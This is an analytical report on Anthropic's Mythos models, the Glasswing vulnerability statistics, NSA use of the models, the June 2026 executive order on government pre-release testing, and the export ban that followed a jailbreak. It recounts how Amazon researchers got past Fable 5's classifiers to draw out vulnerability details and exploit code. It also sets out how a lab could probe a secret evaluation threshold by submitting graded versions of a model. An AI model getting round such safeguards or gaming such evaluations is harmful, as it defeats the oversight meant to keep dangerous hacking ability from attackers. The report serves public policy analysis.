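A week after the announcement, the security firm VulnCheck searched the main public catalogue of software vulnerabilities and found 40 entries that credited Anthropic's researchers or their collaborators. It could tie only one, the FreeBSD flaw, explicitly to Glasswing. On May 22 Anthropic opened a public dashboard. It showed 1,596 vulnerabilities reported to maintainers and 97 patched, according to the security mailing list Openwall (2026).

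| | May 22 | September 8 | November 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by Claude models | 23,019 | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Patched, according to the dashboard | 97 | 421 | 629 |
| Marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger | – | 202 | 217 |

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) used the last row and called the result a "staggering failure". KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German analysis, explains why Anthropic's total is nearly three times as high. The dashboard counts every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they answered the report, while VulnCheck counted only ledger entries marked as fixed. KIberblick also notes that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and ended its article by advertising its products. KIberblick has an interest too, since it runs a small flaw-finding service.

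Dividing either total by 37,966 gives a tiny percentage, but most of those possible flaws are still awaiting review. Anthropic (2026) says on the dashboard that outside firms had reviewed 6,376 of them by November 2 and confirmed 94% as real. Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to maintainers, including some that were unreviewed, and about 12% of the reported flaws had patches. The figures cover all of Anthropic's models, so they don't show how many flaws Mythos Preview found. They also exclude any flaws that Glasswing's partners fixed in their own products. Anthropic said in its May update that the partners had found more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity flaws, but outsiders cannot check that total.

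VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited only 2 of the 442 catalogued vulnerabilities it attributed to Anthropic, and took this as a sign that the company had exaggerated the danger. This is weak evidence, because Anthropic normally kept the details secret until developers had time to issue a patch, which would tend to keep exploitation low even if the vulnerabilities were dangerous.

Results varied widely between projects, so neither the best nor the worst example is a good basis for judging the model. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the file-transfer tool curl, received five "confirmed" findings, but hours of checking showed that only one was a vulnerability, and its severity was low. VulnCheck examined 34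 later reports to curl from Anthropic's scanning service. The project had decided that 19 were not vulnerabilities, rated six as low severity, and had yet to assess the other nine. AISLE had been scanning curl for some time, which may have left fewer serious flaws to find.

The tests support Anthropic's claim that Mythos Preview was much better than its earlier models at exploiting flaws. The evidence is weaker for the claim that it could "surpass all but the most skilled humans", because AISI had tested it only on undefended networks and the maintainers were rejecting some of its findings. Separately, the slow pace of repairs shows that volunteers could not keep up with the reports, and Anthropic had named human review as the bottleneck.

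### The charge of marketing by fear

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, accused Anthropic of "fear-based marketing" in an interview with the podcaster Ashlee Vance. Shopifreaks' *Sam Altman accused Anthropic of fear-based marketing with Claude Mythos* (2026) reported on April 22 that he had compared the company to someone who builds a bomb and then offers its potential victims a shelter for $100 million. He also said that some people in technology used safety to justify keeping AI in a few hands, and that OpenAI would lean towards broader releases.

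OpenAI was restricting its own hacking models at about the same time. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* reported that OpenAI had chosen a tiered release for GPT-5.4-Cyber. It later supplied GPT-5.5-Cyber to vetted defenders through a programme called Trusted Access for Cyber. According to Live in the Future, members included Cisco and Palo Alto Networks. Both companies were also launch partners in Glasswing. OpenAI's programme was open to more people, so Altman could fairly claim that the two companies' restrictions differed in degree. But OpenAI evidently agreed that some models should go to defenders first. It had also faced the same accusation in 2019 over GPT-2.

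Anthropic's May update addressed Altman's complaint without mentioning him. The company wrote that no developer, including Anthropic, had safeguards strong enough to prevent people from misusing such a model, and that Anthropic would release models of this kind to everyone once it had them. It hoped early access would let important defenders repair their software before attackers had similar tools. OpenAI's programme rested on similar reasoning. This is a coherent reason to restrict access, but a company that wanted the publicity would also give it.

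Anthropic may also have withheld the model because it was short of computing capacity. The Decoder cites a *Financial Times* report, based on "multiple people with knowledge of the matter", that the company was holding the model back until it had enough capacity to serve customers. Anthropic had suffered outages and was at times limiting use of Claude at busy hours, so the report is plausible. If it is right, Anthropic gave up few sales by waiting, and officials should not treat the decision as a sacrifice that proves the company's sincerity. Anthropic may have both lacked capacity and feared misuse, and the public evidence does not show which mattered more.

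The security expert Bruce Schneier was harsher about the evidence. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) called the project "a fantastic PR move" and denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. AISI's results are more about complete attacks than about finding flaws, so they don't settle that point. Mozilla's experience is evidence against his claim, as are two academic tests of exploitation that ranked Mythos Preview first, although Anthropic had supported the development of both tests. His stronger objection was that the company asked people to trust it about data they could not see.

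### The White House, Congress and civilian agencies

Some officials knew about Mythos Preview before the public did. The April 7 announcement refers to "ongoing discussions" with the US government about what the model could do in attack and defence. Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* then reported that the White House and the company were discussing terms for federal agencies to use it. Agencies had asked the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees them for the president, whether they could use the model, and the office replied by email that it was looking into it.

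The Treasury and the Department of Energy had an obvious interest in Mythos because they help protect banks and the electricity grid. They could use it to look for weaknesses in those systems before an attacker did. Anthropic's bans on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons would hardly affect such work. An unnamed administration official told Axios that every agency except the Department of War wanted to use Anthropic. The official also said the company was making progress with the White House but none with the department. When Dario Amodei met Susie Wiles, the chief of staff, and Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, on April 17, Axios' sources expected the next steps to concern departments other than the Pentagon.

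A second unnamed official accused Anthropic of "fear tactics" and of using Mythos "to find friendly ears in the government", then added, "They're succeeding." An official who dislikes the company has little reason to exaggerate its success, so the last remark is useful evidence that the warnings had an effect. The accusation about motive is only an opinion, because the official offered nothing to support it.

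Anthropic and OpenAI gave separate classified briefings to staff of the House Homeland Security Committee. A committee aide told Axios that the briefings covered the new models, their implications for the security of critical infrastructure, and a White House memo accusing China of copying American models. Anthropic said it regularly briefed congressional staff on its models' capabilities, and OpenAI said it had also briefed other committees and the White House. Because the committee briefings were classified, outsiders can't compare what either lab told Congress with what it told the public.

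### The NSA's access and its contract

Most of what the public knows about the NSA's use of Mythos comes from anonymous sources. In April, one of Axios' two sources said use of the model was also spreading within the Department of War. Britain's equivalent agencies were more open and said they had access through AISI.

Later reports described a growing role for the model at the NSA. TechRepublic's *Anthropic’s Mythos AI Reportedly Enters NSA Offensive Cyber Planning* says the agency was reportedly among the first 40 or so organisations with access, and tried the model on its own systems before looking for weaknesses in Microsoft's. In June the *Financial Times* reported that about half a dozen Anthropic engineers were working inside the NSA. Tom's Hardware's *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims* took the newspaper to mean that offensive operations using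 the model were under way, while TechRepublic wrote that the NSA had begun exploring them. Small Wars Journal's *Financial Times* (2026) cautioned that the exact scope of the work was unconfirmed. If the engineers did help with offensive operations, that help would not break either of Anthropic's two restrictions, because the company's terms for national security customers already allowed offensive hacking.

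The fullest account of the contract is *White House approves $9B for spy agencies to catch up on AI* (2026), a *New York Times* article that The Philadelphia Inquirer ran on May 23. According to unnamed US officials, Wiles had authorised the NSA to keep using an advanced Anthropic model despite the designation, and the agency and Anthropic were finalising a classified contract. The contract left out the "any lawful use" clause over which the Pentagon had broken with Anthropic, and it barred the NSA from using the model on Americans' data. The White House wanted it to be a template for agreements with other companies. Anthropic and the NSA declined to comment. A White House spokesman would not discuss the details and complained of "selectively sourced, unverified claims".

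These terms were a smaller victory for Anthropic than they appear, because they added little to the legal limits the government already faced. The law forbids the NSA to gather intelligence inside the United States and restricts what it may collect about Americans abroad. Officials told the *Times* that the spy agencies were therefore comfortable with the limit. The Pentagon had objected to the principle of a supplier setting limits, and nothing in the reported contract suggests that it had dropped that objection.

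Officials also gave a technical reason for the NSA's choice, unrelated to Anthropic's warnings. The newest versions of ChatGPT needed Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, which the agencies' classified networks lacked. Mythos ran best on those chips but could also run on the previous generation. OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon also did not cover the NSA. So for a time, the agency could not easily have replaced Mythos with OpenAI's latest model, even if that model had been just as good.

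By August the arrangement still seemed provisional. Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* reported that the NSA had obtained carve-outs with Anthropic and, citing the *New York Times*, that it was using versions of Mythos experimentally. The agency was testing the defences of US military networks and the model's ability to find weaknesses in those of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. The article did not say whether the parties had signed the contract. Parts of the NSA had temporarily lost access in June because of an export control dispute. Tim Kosiba, the agency's deputy director, said on the record that it wanted access to every company's models but did not say which ones it was using.

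### Why relations improved

The public announcement accounts for little of the NSA's interest. The unnamed official who spoke to Axios said that all the intelligence agencies already used Anthropic. If the NSA was among the first organisations to receive Mythos Preview, as two reports suggest, it had arranged access by the time of the announcement or very soon afterwards. Private disclosures may well have persuaded the agency to try the model. After trying it, the agency could judge the capability for itself, and the shortage of newer chips gave it another reason to keep using the model.

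Civilian agencies, by contrast, knew mainly what Anthropic and, later, AISI had published, and they asked the Office of Management and Budget about Mythos by name. Foreign governments reacted similarly. CEPA, a policy institute, records that the governor of the Bank of England pressed for access, that Germany's cybersecurity agency entered talks with Anthropic, and that the European Commission asked whether the model counted as high-risk under EU law. They had heard a frightening description of a model they could not buy, and none of them had been in a quarrel with the company, so the wish to end one can't explain their interest.

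Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos Preview probably mattered as much as its description of the model. If the company had put the model on general sale, an agency could have bought it through an ordinary cloud supplier where the court rulings allowed. Because Anthropic chose who got access, agencies had to negotiate, and the negotiations reached Wiles and Bessent. Anthropic could have told the NSA as much about the model in a private briefing, but banks and power companies would not then have asked the government what it was doing to protect them.

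The announcement would have achieved much less without a capable model behind it. AISI confirmed the main claim within weeks, and a poor result would have made it easy for the company's critics in the administration to dismiss its warnings. Judge Lin's injunction also mattered, because it left civilian agencies free to deal with Anthropic. The announcement is best seen as widening and speeding up an improvement that the model's ability, the injunction and the NSA's existing ties had made possible. The improvement did not extend to the leadership of the Department of War, which already thought highly of Claude in February, when a defence official told Axios that the talks were continuing only because "these guys are that good".

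## The June 2026 executive order and the NSA's secret testing

By May 2026 the White House had drafted an executive order on testing models with hacking abilities like those of Mythos Preview. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that the White House invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to watch President Trump sign it on May 21. Trump called off the ceremony hours beforehand. On June 2 he signed a version that asked labs for less time with their models.

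### How 90 days became 30

Under the May draft, labs would have given the government up to 90 days with a model before release. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had indicated they favoured voluntary vetting. Both were already restricting their strongest hacking models, so the draft would have changed little for them. Semafor's sources said that Elon Musk of xAI, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises Trump on AI, had persuaded the White House to halt the order. According to Gizmodo, other Trump supporters had urged him to sign it, in a letter from Steve Bannon and more than 60 other conservative leaders.

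Trump told reporters he "didn't like certain aspects" of the draft and did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China. An unnamed source in Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) said Trump "just hates regulation".

Pompilio (2026) notes in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* that the signed text was nearly identical to a draft Politico had published on May 22. But the government's time with a model was cut to 30 days. In Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA*, Sacks called the shorter period a "game changer" because labs could now take part without delaying their releases.

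He is right if the government's review can run alongside work the lab would be doing anyway. Suppose a lab spends 30 days on its own final tests, and each further day of delay costs it $20 million in sales. A 30-day review during those tests costs it nothing, while a 90-day review adds 60 days and costs $1.2 billion. If the goodwill of federal agencies is worth $500 million to the lab, it will accept the shorter review but not the longer one. The government may therefore see more models under the weaker order, though it has less time with each. Thirty days is still much longer than the week or less that some outside testers have had.

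### What the order sets up

Executive Order 14409 gave officials from the Treasury, the NSA and the Department of Homeland Security 60 days to build, among other things, a classified benchmark. The NSA's director uses it, after consulting the White House and other agencies, to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". The threshold concerns only hacking, so a model that is dangerous only in biology would not be covered. Officials share the assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a lab may never learn its own model's score.

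The other is the voluntary framework for early access. A lab can ask whether a model still under development would be covered, then give the government access for up to 30 days on terms meant to protect the lab's trade secrets and prevent theft. The lab and the government also choose trusted partners, who get the model early so they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

The order's 30 days end when the lab plans to give the model to its trusted partners, though many descriptions wrongly put the end at the public launch. The order doesn't limit how long the partners may have the model to themselves, so a lab that follows every step could wait much longer than a month before selling it to everyone else.

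Under the order, none of this may be read as authority for a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Officials therefore cannot use the order itself to block a release, but a later clause preserves agencies' powers under other laws. The Commerce Department used one of those powers, export control, against two Anthropic models the same month. The order also creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court, so a lab that felt coerced would have to sue under another law.

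### What a secret threshold rewards

If the threshold were public, a lab could train a model to score just below it, or stop trying to draw out the model's abilities once the score came close. Secrecy makes this harder, but it also means labs can't argue that the threshold is in the wrong place. Ropes & Gray point out that developers may not know in advance whether a model will be covered, and that the public gets no chance to comment on the criteria, though it usually does when the government sets standards. Christopher Koopman, who runs the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, objected that only the handover of the model is voluntary, because a developer "can't decline the label."

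A lab could still learn roughly where the threshold lies by submitting several versions of a model. Suppose it believes the threshold falls between 40 and 80 on its own hacking test. It submits a version that scores 60, then one that scores 50 or 70, depending on the answer. Each answer halves the range, so three narrow it from 40 points to 5. The real estimate would be rougher, because the lab's test and the NSA's would not rank every model alike. In August, according to Axios, officials encouraged companies to submit models close to release instead of early versions, which would leave less room for this kind of probing.

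Whether a lab wants its model covered depends on its customers. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) warn in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*, a guide from the law firm Skadden, that labs that stay out may find it harder to win government contracts or get early access to federal cybersecurity resources. A lab that sells to banks and power companies might welcome the label as proof of its model's ability, while one that sells mainly to consumers would face the delay with little benefit.

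Labs should gain less from exaggerating their models' capabilities under the order, because the NSA can run the tests itself. Understatement is harder to detect. The NSA can test any model on sale, but not one that a lab uses only internally and never submits. The order does make candour less risky. In Ding's model of rival labs, advanced labs keep quiet because a public warning may prompt a competitor to speed up. The framework lets them tell the government without publishing anything, though competitors might still guess the reason for a late launch.

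### The request to limit GPT-5.6

OpenAI faced a government review before the framework existed. On June 25, Axios reported in *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* that the White House Offices of the National Cyber Director and of Science and Technology Policy had asked the company to give GPT-5.6 only to partners the government approved. According to Axios, this was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. A source said the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model.

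OpenAI complied, releasing the model's three versions, Sol, Terra and Luna, to about 20 companies on June 26. The Decoder reported that Sam Altman had told staff the government would approve access "on a customer by customer basis". Publicly, OpenAI said only that it had told the government which companies were taking part. It objected to such a process becoming "the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from people who needed them, including cyber defenders. OpenAI had agreed to it because it thought this was the quickest way to a wide release.

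Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) adds that OpenAI had been previewing the model to officials for about a month, and had expected a staggered release but not government approval of each customer. Early disclosure therefore did not spare OpenAI from restrictions. It may have limited the damage, since Anthropic had to withdraw models that customers were already using, but the two cases differ in too many ways to show that OpenAI's openness was the reason. The comparison with Mythos is more informative, because Anthropic's claims about that model in April had given officials a standard for deciding when a competitor's model needed restricting.

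OpenAI also played down the danger. It said that Sol was better at helping people find and fix flaws than at reliably carrying out complete attacks, and that the model fell short of "critical", the highest risk level in the company's own safety rules. OpenAI had an obvious reason to say this, since it was trying to get restrictions lifted. The government could check these claims because CAISI was testing the model while OpenAI's technical staff stayed in Washington to answer questions.

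On July 7 a source told Axios that the administration had approved OpenAI's release of the model, which went on general sale on July 9, 13 days after the preview began. A White House official disputed the source's account. "No such permission is required or granted," the official said, adding that companies alone decide when and how widely to release their models.

### Test results the public cannot see

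Outsiders could compare OpenAI's account of GPT-5.6 with CAISI's findings only if CAISI published them. On June 9 the *Wall Street Journal*, citing unnamed sources, had reported that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing reports on its model reviews while agencies implemented the order. According to Gizmodo's summary, the instruction came amid growing concern that models such as Mythos could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons.

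Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, raised this with the two White House offices in a letter dated June 26, the day of OpenAI's limited release (Senator Budd's office, 2026). He supported the NSA's role in testing but asked the administration to let CAISI keep working and, "to the extent possible, allow its research to be published". He argued that published findings help other researchers and that CAISI's reports on DeepSeek had warned American businesses about insecure Chinese models. The letter relies on the *Journal*'s report, so it does not independently confirm the instruction.

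Keeping some results secret makes sense because a detailed account of what a model can break into would help attackers. But a general finding, such as whether a model can complete a known simulated attack, reveals much less, and Britain's AISI published such a finding about Mythos Preview. Without such reports, the public has to rely on a lab's claims about its model's abilities, even when the government has measured them.

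### The unpublished framework

On August 3 the White House said it had finished the voluntary framework by the August 1 deadline but would not release it. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The order requires the benchmark, but not the framework, to be classified. An official told Axios that the administration would not necessarily "broadcast" information just because it was unclassified. On August 4 more companies, including Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, reviewed the framework at the White House and, according to Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026), agreed to the arrangement.

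The public knows about the framework's contents only through unnamed people at or near those meetings. They told Axios that a covered model must be closed (the developer does not let others download it), have state-of-the-art capabilities, and pose national security risks. The framework reportedly does not define "state-of-the-art capabilities" or "national security risks." If officials take "state of the art" literally, a lab could avoid review by being second, because a model that only matches a competitor's would not be ahead of the field. Labs would then have a reason not to advertise a lead.

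The review could also disrupt a lab's own work, a problem the order does not mention. During the 30 days, the sources said, the model would sit in a high-security environment and "employees would be limited from accessing" it. Nolan takes this to mean the lab's own staff. If she is right, the lab would lose some use of its best model for a month, including for research on the next one, which would weaken Sacks's argument that a review need not slow anyone down.

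Excluding open models leaves out the strongest Chinese systems, many of which anyone can download. Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist at Monument Advocacy, said in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) that the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for these systems because it depends on cooperation. Another source said the framework relies on companies wanting to stay in the government's "good graces", and that China does not care about that.

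### The dispute over "voluntary"

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime". A lab that hopes for federal contracts, and has just seen the government force a competitor's models off the market, can't easily turn down a White House request. The GPT-5.6 case supports his view, since OpenAI accepted limits it had not expected and said it disliked. Ropes & Gray had said in June that voluntary rules might become expectations, and that companies that stayed out might face informal pressure.

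Other critics objected more to the secrecy than to the pressure. In *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026), Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations said the country could not regulate its most important technology with "secret, voluntary rules". Smaller labs told Nolan they feared customers would prefer "government-approved" models from the big companies. Representative Lori Trahan wanted a civilian agency in charge, one the public could see and question. By September federal agencies faced a lawsuit over the framework. *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (Hale, 2026) covers the lawsuit and criticism from the group Protect Democracy.

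The administration argues that participation is voluntary and that hacking tools this powerful require agencies to work together and with industry. The order presents cooperation as an alternative to the "overly burdensome regulation" it attributes to the Biden administration. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI described its limits on GPT-5.6 as voluntary, in contrast to the controls on Anthropic. *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says the order is unlikely to change much, because most major labs had already agreed to let CAISI test their models before release.

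Both sides can be right, since a request may have no legal force and still be too costly to refuse. The White House's account would be more convincing if a lab had refused such a request and kept its contracts.

Even a voluntary scheme needs an impartial tester, and critics have the better argument on whether the NSA is one. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert in a position to catch mistakes. The NSA is also a customer, and its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said in August that it wanted access to every company's models. When the agency labels a model as covered, it may get to examine that model before the public does. The label could therefore serve the NSA's own needs as well as public safety, though nothing published shows that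 this has affected a decision.

Kosiba did not disclose whether any lab had given the NSA an unreleased model. Defense One noted that his remarks did not show the review programme was fully operating. Google had said in July that it gave the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release, but the framework was not yet complete at that point.

### Models the government reportedly rejected

On December 6, VandeHei (2026) reported in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the agency examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally slows them down. He compared this to "a secret regulatory regime" and wrote that the administration had "rejected or pulled back several models". VandeHei had spent the week talking to people in Washington and San Francisco, and he praised the policy as smart and proactive.

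The claim about rejected models remains unconfirmed. The article gives no source for it and does not name the models, the labs or the dates. "Several" might refer mostly to the cases already public, GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's two export-controlled models, although VandeHei's wording suggests there were more. The meaning of "rejected" is also unclear. The order gives the NSA no power to forbid a release, so either the labs agreed to hold models back or another agency used a different law.

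Two days later the NSA told Axios that it was "not slowing down advances in technology, contrary to reports", and that it was helping labs protect their models and staff from foreign spies, according to Lotz (2026) in *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats*. The quoted statement did not mention rejected models. The denial contradicts the tone of VandeHei's report more than its details, because an agency could delay one product and still believe that it was not slowing the technology. DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats*, observed that the NSA also did not say whether it had asked labs to pause or narrow their cryptography research.

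If the report is right, it also makes it harder for outsiders to tell why a lab is withholding a model. In April, Anthropic presented its restrictions on Mythos Preview as its own decision, and people could argue about whether its motive was caution, publicity or a shortage of computing power. A lab that withholds a model now may be acting at the government's request, and the classified process may prevent it from saying so.

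## The export ban on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026

On June 9, 2026, a week after President Trump signed the executive order, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of one model in the same class as Mythos Preview. Fable 5 went on general sale. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to members of Project Glasswing, the programme for chosen defenders. Three days later, the Commerce Department restricted both versions, and Anthropic turned them off for all customers worldwide.

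Fable 5's main protection was a set of classifiers, separate AI systems that look for dangerous requests. When they flagged a request about hacking, biology or chemistry, or an attempt to copy the model, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead. Anthropic wrote in its launch announcement that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Outsiders competing for rewards had spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, which unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities. Britain's AISI, however, had made progress towards one in a short trial. Anthropic thought it probably could not prevent such jailbreaks completely, and aimed to make them slow and costly.

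### Amazon's report and the shutdown

On the evening of Thursday, June 11, Amazon told administration officials that its researchers had bypassed some of Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon had invested billions of dollars in Anthropic and supplied much of its computing power, so it had little obvious reason to raise a false alarm. *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026) reports that at least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning. It is unclear whether Amazon ran its tests on its own initiative. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Politico source who said the government had asked for Amazon's feedback on the model.

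Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. A source at the company told Axios that at 1 p.m. the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take down both models, citing a "national security threat" without further details. The directive arrived at 5:21 p.m. and required a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic employees, could use either model inside or outside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it blocked access for everyone. Users lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m.

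The two sides disagree about whether Anthropic could have avoided the ban. David Sacks, the president's adviser, wrote that the administration had asked Dario Amodei to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model and that Amodei had refused, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). A senior White House official told Politico that the controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours", as quoted in IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*. People close to Anthropic said the company had told the government about the launch several times and heard no objection, and that nobody had warned it of a national security threat before the 90-minute deadline.

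Both accounts may be largely accurate. Amodei evidently knew about the jailbreak, because he argued in several calls that it was narrow. But Anthropic said that evening that the government had given it only verbal evidence, so Amodei may have had to choose between withdrawing the company's best product and defying the White House before seeing any written evidence.

The controls lasted 18 days. On June 26, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to an approved list of organisations, but Fable 5 remained unavailable. The list covered more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

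### The legal basis for the ban

The Commerce Department used an "is-informed letter", a private notice telling a company that a particular export needs a licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes that the department sends such letters fairly regularly to firms that sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The letters usually concern particular buyers, but the one to Anthropic covered every foreign national.

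The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the two legal authorities Lutnick cited. A section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A regulation, Section 744.22(b), lets the department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that a product will reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. The letter also covered "deemed exports". Showing controlled technology to a foreign national in California counts as a deemed export, so the controls could apply inside Anthropic's own offices.

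News reports differed on whether Lutnick had explained the restrictions. *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg story in the News Times, reports that he gave no basis for them but threatened criminal and civil penalties. *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters story in the Miami Herald, reports that he named a risk of use by Chinese or Russian military intelligence. Both reports could be accurate if he named the kind of risk the regulation requires but gave no facts to support it.

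These laws probably do not reach that far. Customers send requests to a model on a company's computers and receive answers, but never receive the model itself. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Commerce Department said that using software remotely in this way is not an export. Mayer Brown also points to a bill in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, that would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the department does not already have that power. The bill is only modest evidence, since legislators sometimes write a law to settle a doubt. The old opinions are a bigger problem for the government, because companies have relied on them for years and the department still has them on its website.

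The department had also never treated an AI model itself, as distinct from its source code or weights (the numbers set during training), as controlled technology. The regulations define technology as information required to develop, produce or use some other item, and Lutnick's letter did not identify that item. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking ability gives the worry about foreign intelligence services a factual basis. But a worry about Chinese spies does not obviously justify cutting off users in Canada, and the firm finds no precedent for turning a rule about certain countries into a worldwide ban.

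Legion LegalTech, an American firm, took that objection to court. It sued on June 23 after losing access to Fable 5, The Next Web (2026) reports. According to TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*, the firm employed Canadian developers and argued that no existing export classification covered access to cloud-hosted models. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* records that the firm dropped the suit once Anthropic restored access. No court ruled on the firm's argument in that case, so the government could try the same method again.

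### Why the government acted

The evidence is strongest for the jailbreak. Sacks, White House officials and Anthropic agree that Amazon reported one and that the order followed. Anthropic's June 30 account, *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), says the researchers got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one.

The evidence that this was dangerous is much weaker. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could find the same vulnerabilities, and that all eight models it tested, including the small and cheap Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, read Amazon's report and told Axios that the government's response was "way out of line" with its contents. Anthropic had chosen to share the report with her, but Alex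 Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook who had spoken with technical staff involved in the dispute, reached a similar view.

The government may have worried less about what Amazon found than about what someone else might find next. A few harmless results cannot prove that a jailbreak will never produce harmful ones, so officials could have had a reasonable fear without evidence of a serious breach. They still needed to explain why a short delay for more testing would not have been enough, and Sacks says Amodei rejected a delay.

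Another explanation, still unconfirmed, is that a group linked to China had obtained Mythos. Albergotti (2026), in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, attributes this to one person familiar with the matter, and could not establish which group it was, how it gained access or how the White House knew. Anthropic said the White House had not raised Chinese access in their talks about the jailbreak and the controls. Lutnick's reference to Chinese military intelligence adds little support, since the regulation he cited applies only where there is a risk of that kind.

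The NSA story spread furthest and has the least support. On June 11 Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, quoted the NSA's director, General Joshua Rudd, as saying that Mythos had broken into "almost all of our classified systems" within hours. TechSpot's *Anthropic Mythos AI reportedly cracked NSA classified systems* notes that Warner spoke a day before the ban. *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos Allegedly Breaches NSA Systems* (2026) described the test as a key trigger for the restrictions.

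Shashank Joshi, defence editor of *The Economist*, which had printed the quotation, wrote on June 21 that a US official had told him Warner misunderstood Rudd (Defense One, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*, 2026). The NSA had been using Mythos in red-team tests of its own networks. The correction is also secondhand, from an unnamed official, so it doesn't settle how well Mythos performed. In either account, the only link between the test and the ban is their timing.

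The test could still have made officials more nervous about a jailbreak. An administration official told Axios that any model at the level of Mythos or above would have to go through the administration, so the government could make sure its national security systems were hardened enough. That would be a natural concern after seeing a model break into those systems, though the official did not mention the test.

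It is harder to tell whether political hostility motivated the order. The administration was still defending in court its designations of Anthropic as a supply chain risk, and Anthropic was the only company to receive such an order. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* reports that the administration called Moussouris a "radical Democrat" after she reviewed Amazon's findings, although she had helped the Defense Department create its programme to reward people who report flaws. Sacks denied that the earlier dispute had played a part, but he would probably have denied it either way. Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in the same administration, wrote that he could not tell whether the order was "lawfare against Anthropic in particular or extreme national-security hawkery".

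The government's next steps suggest that hostility does not fully explain the ban. Within two weeks it had asked OpenAI, with which it had no such quarrel, to limit GPT-5.6, and by the end of June it had lifted the controls on Anthropic. It still treated the two companies differently, sending OpenAI a request before launch and Anthropic an order after launch. Personal relations also seem to have mattered. People familiar with the talks told Wingrove and Metz (2026, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*) that Amodei's hands-off role reduced friction, while Tom Brown, another co-founder, met Lutnick. Most likely, Amazon's report set off the ban, and officials who already distrusted Anthropic were less willing to accept its assurances.

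### Anthropic's words in April and June

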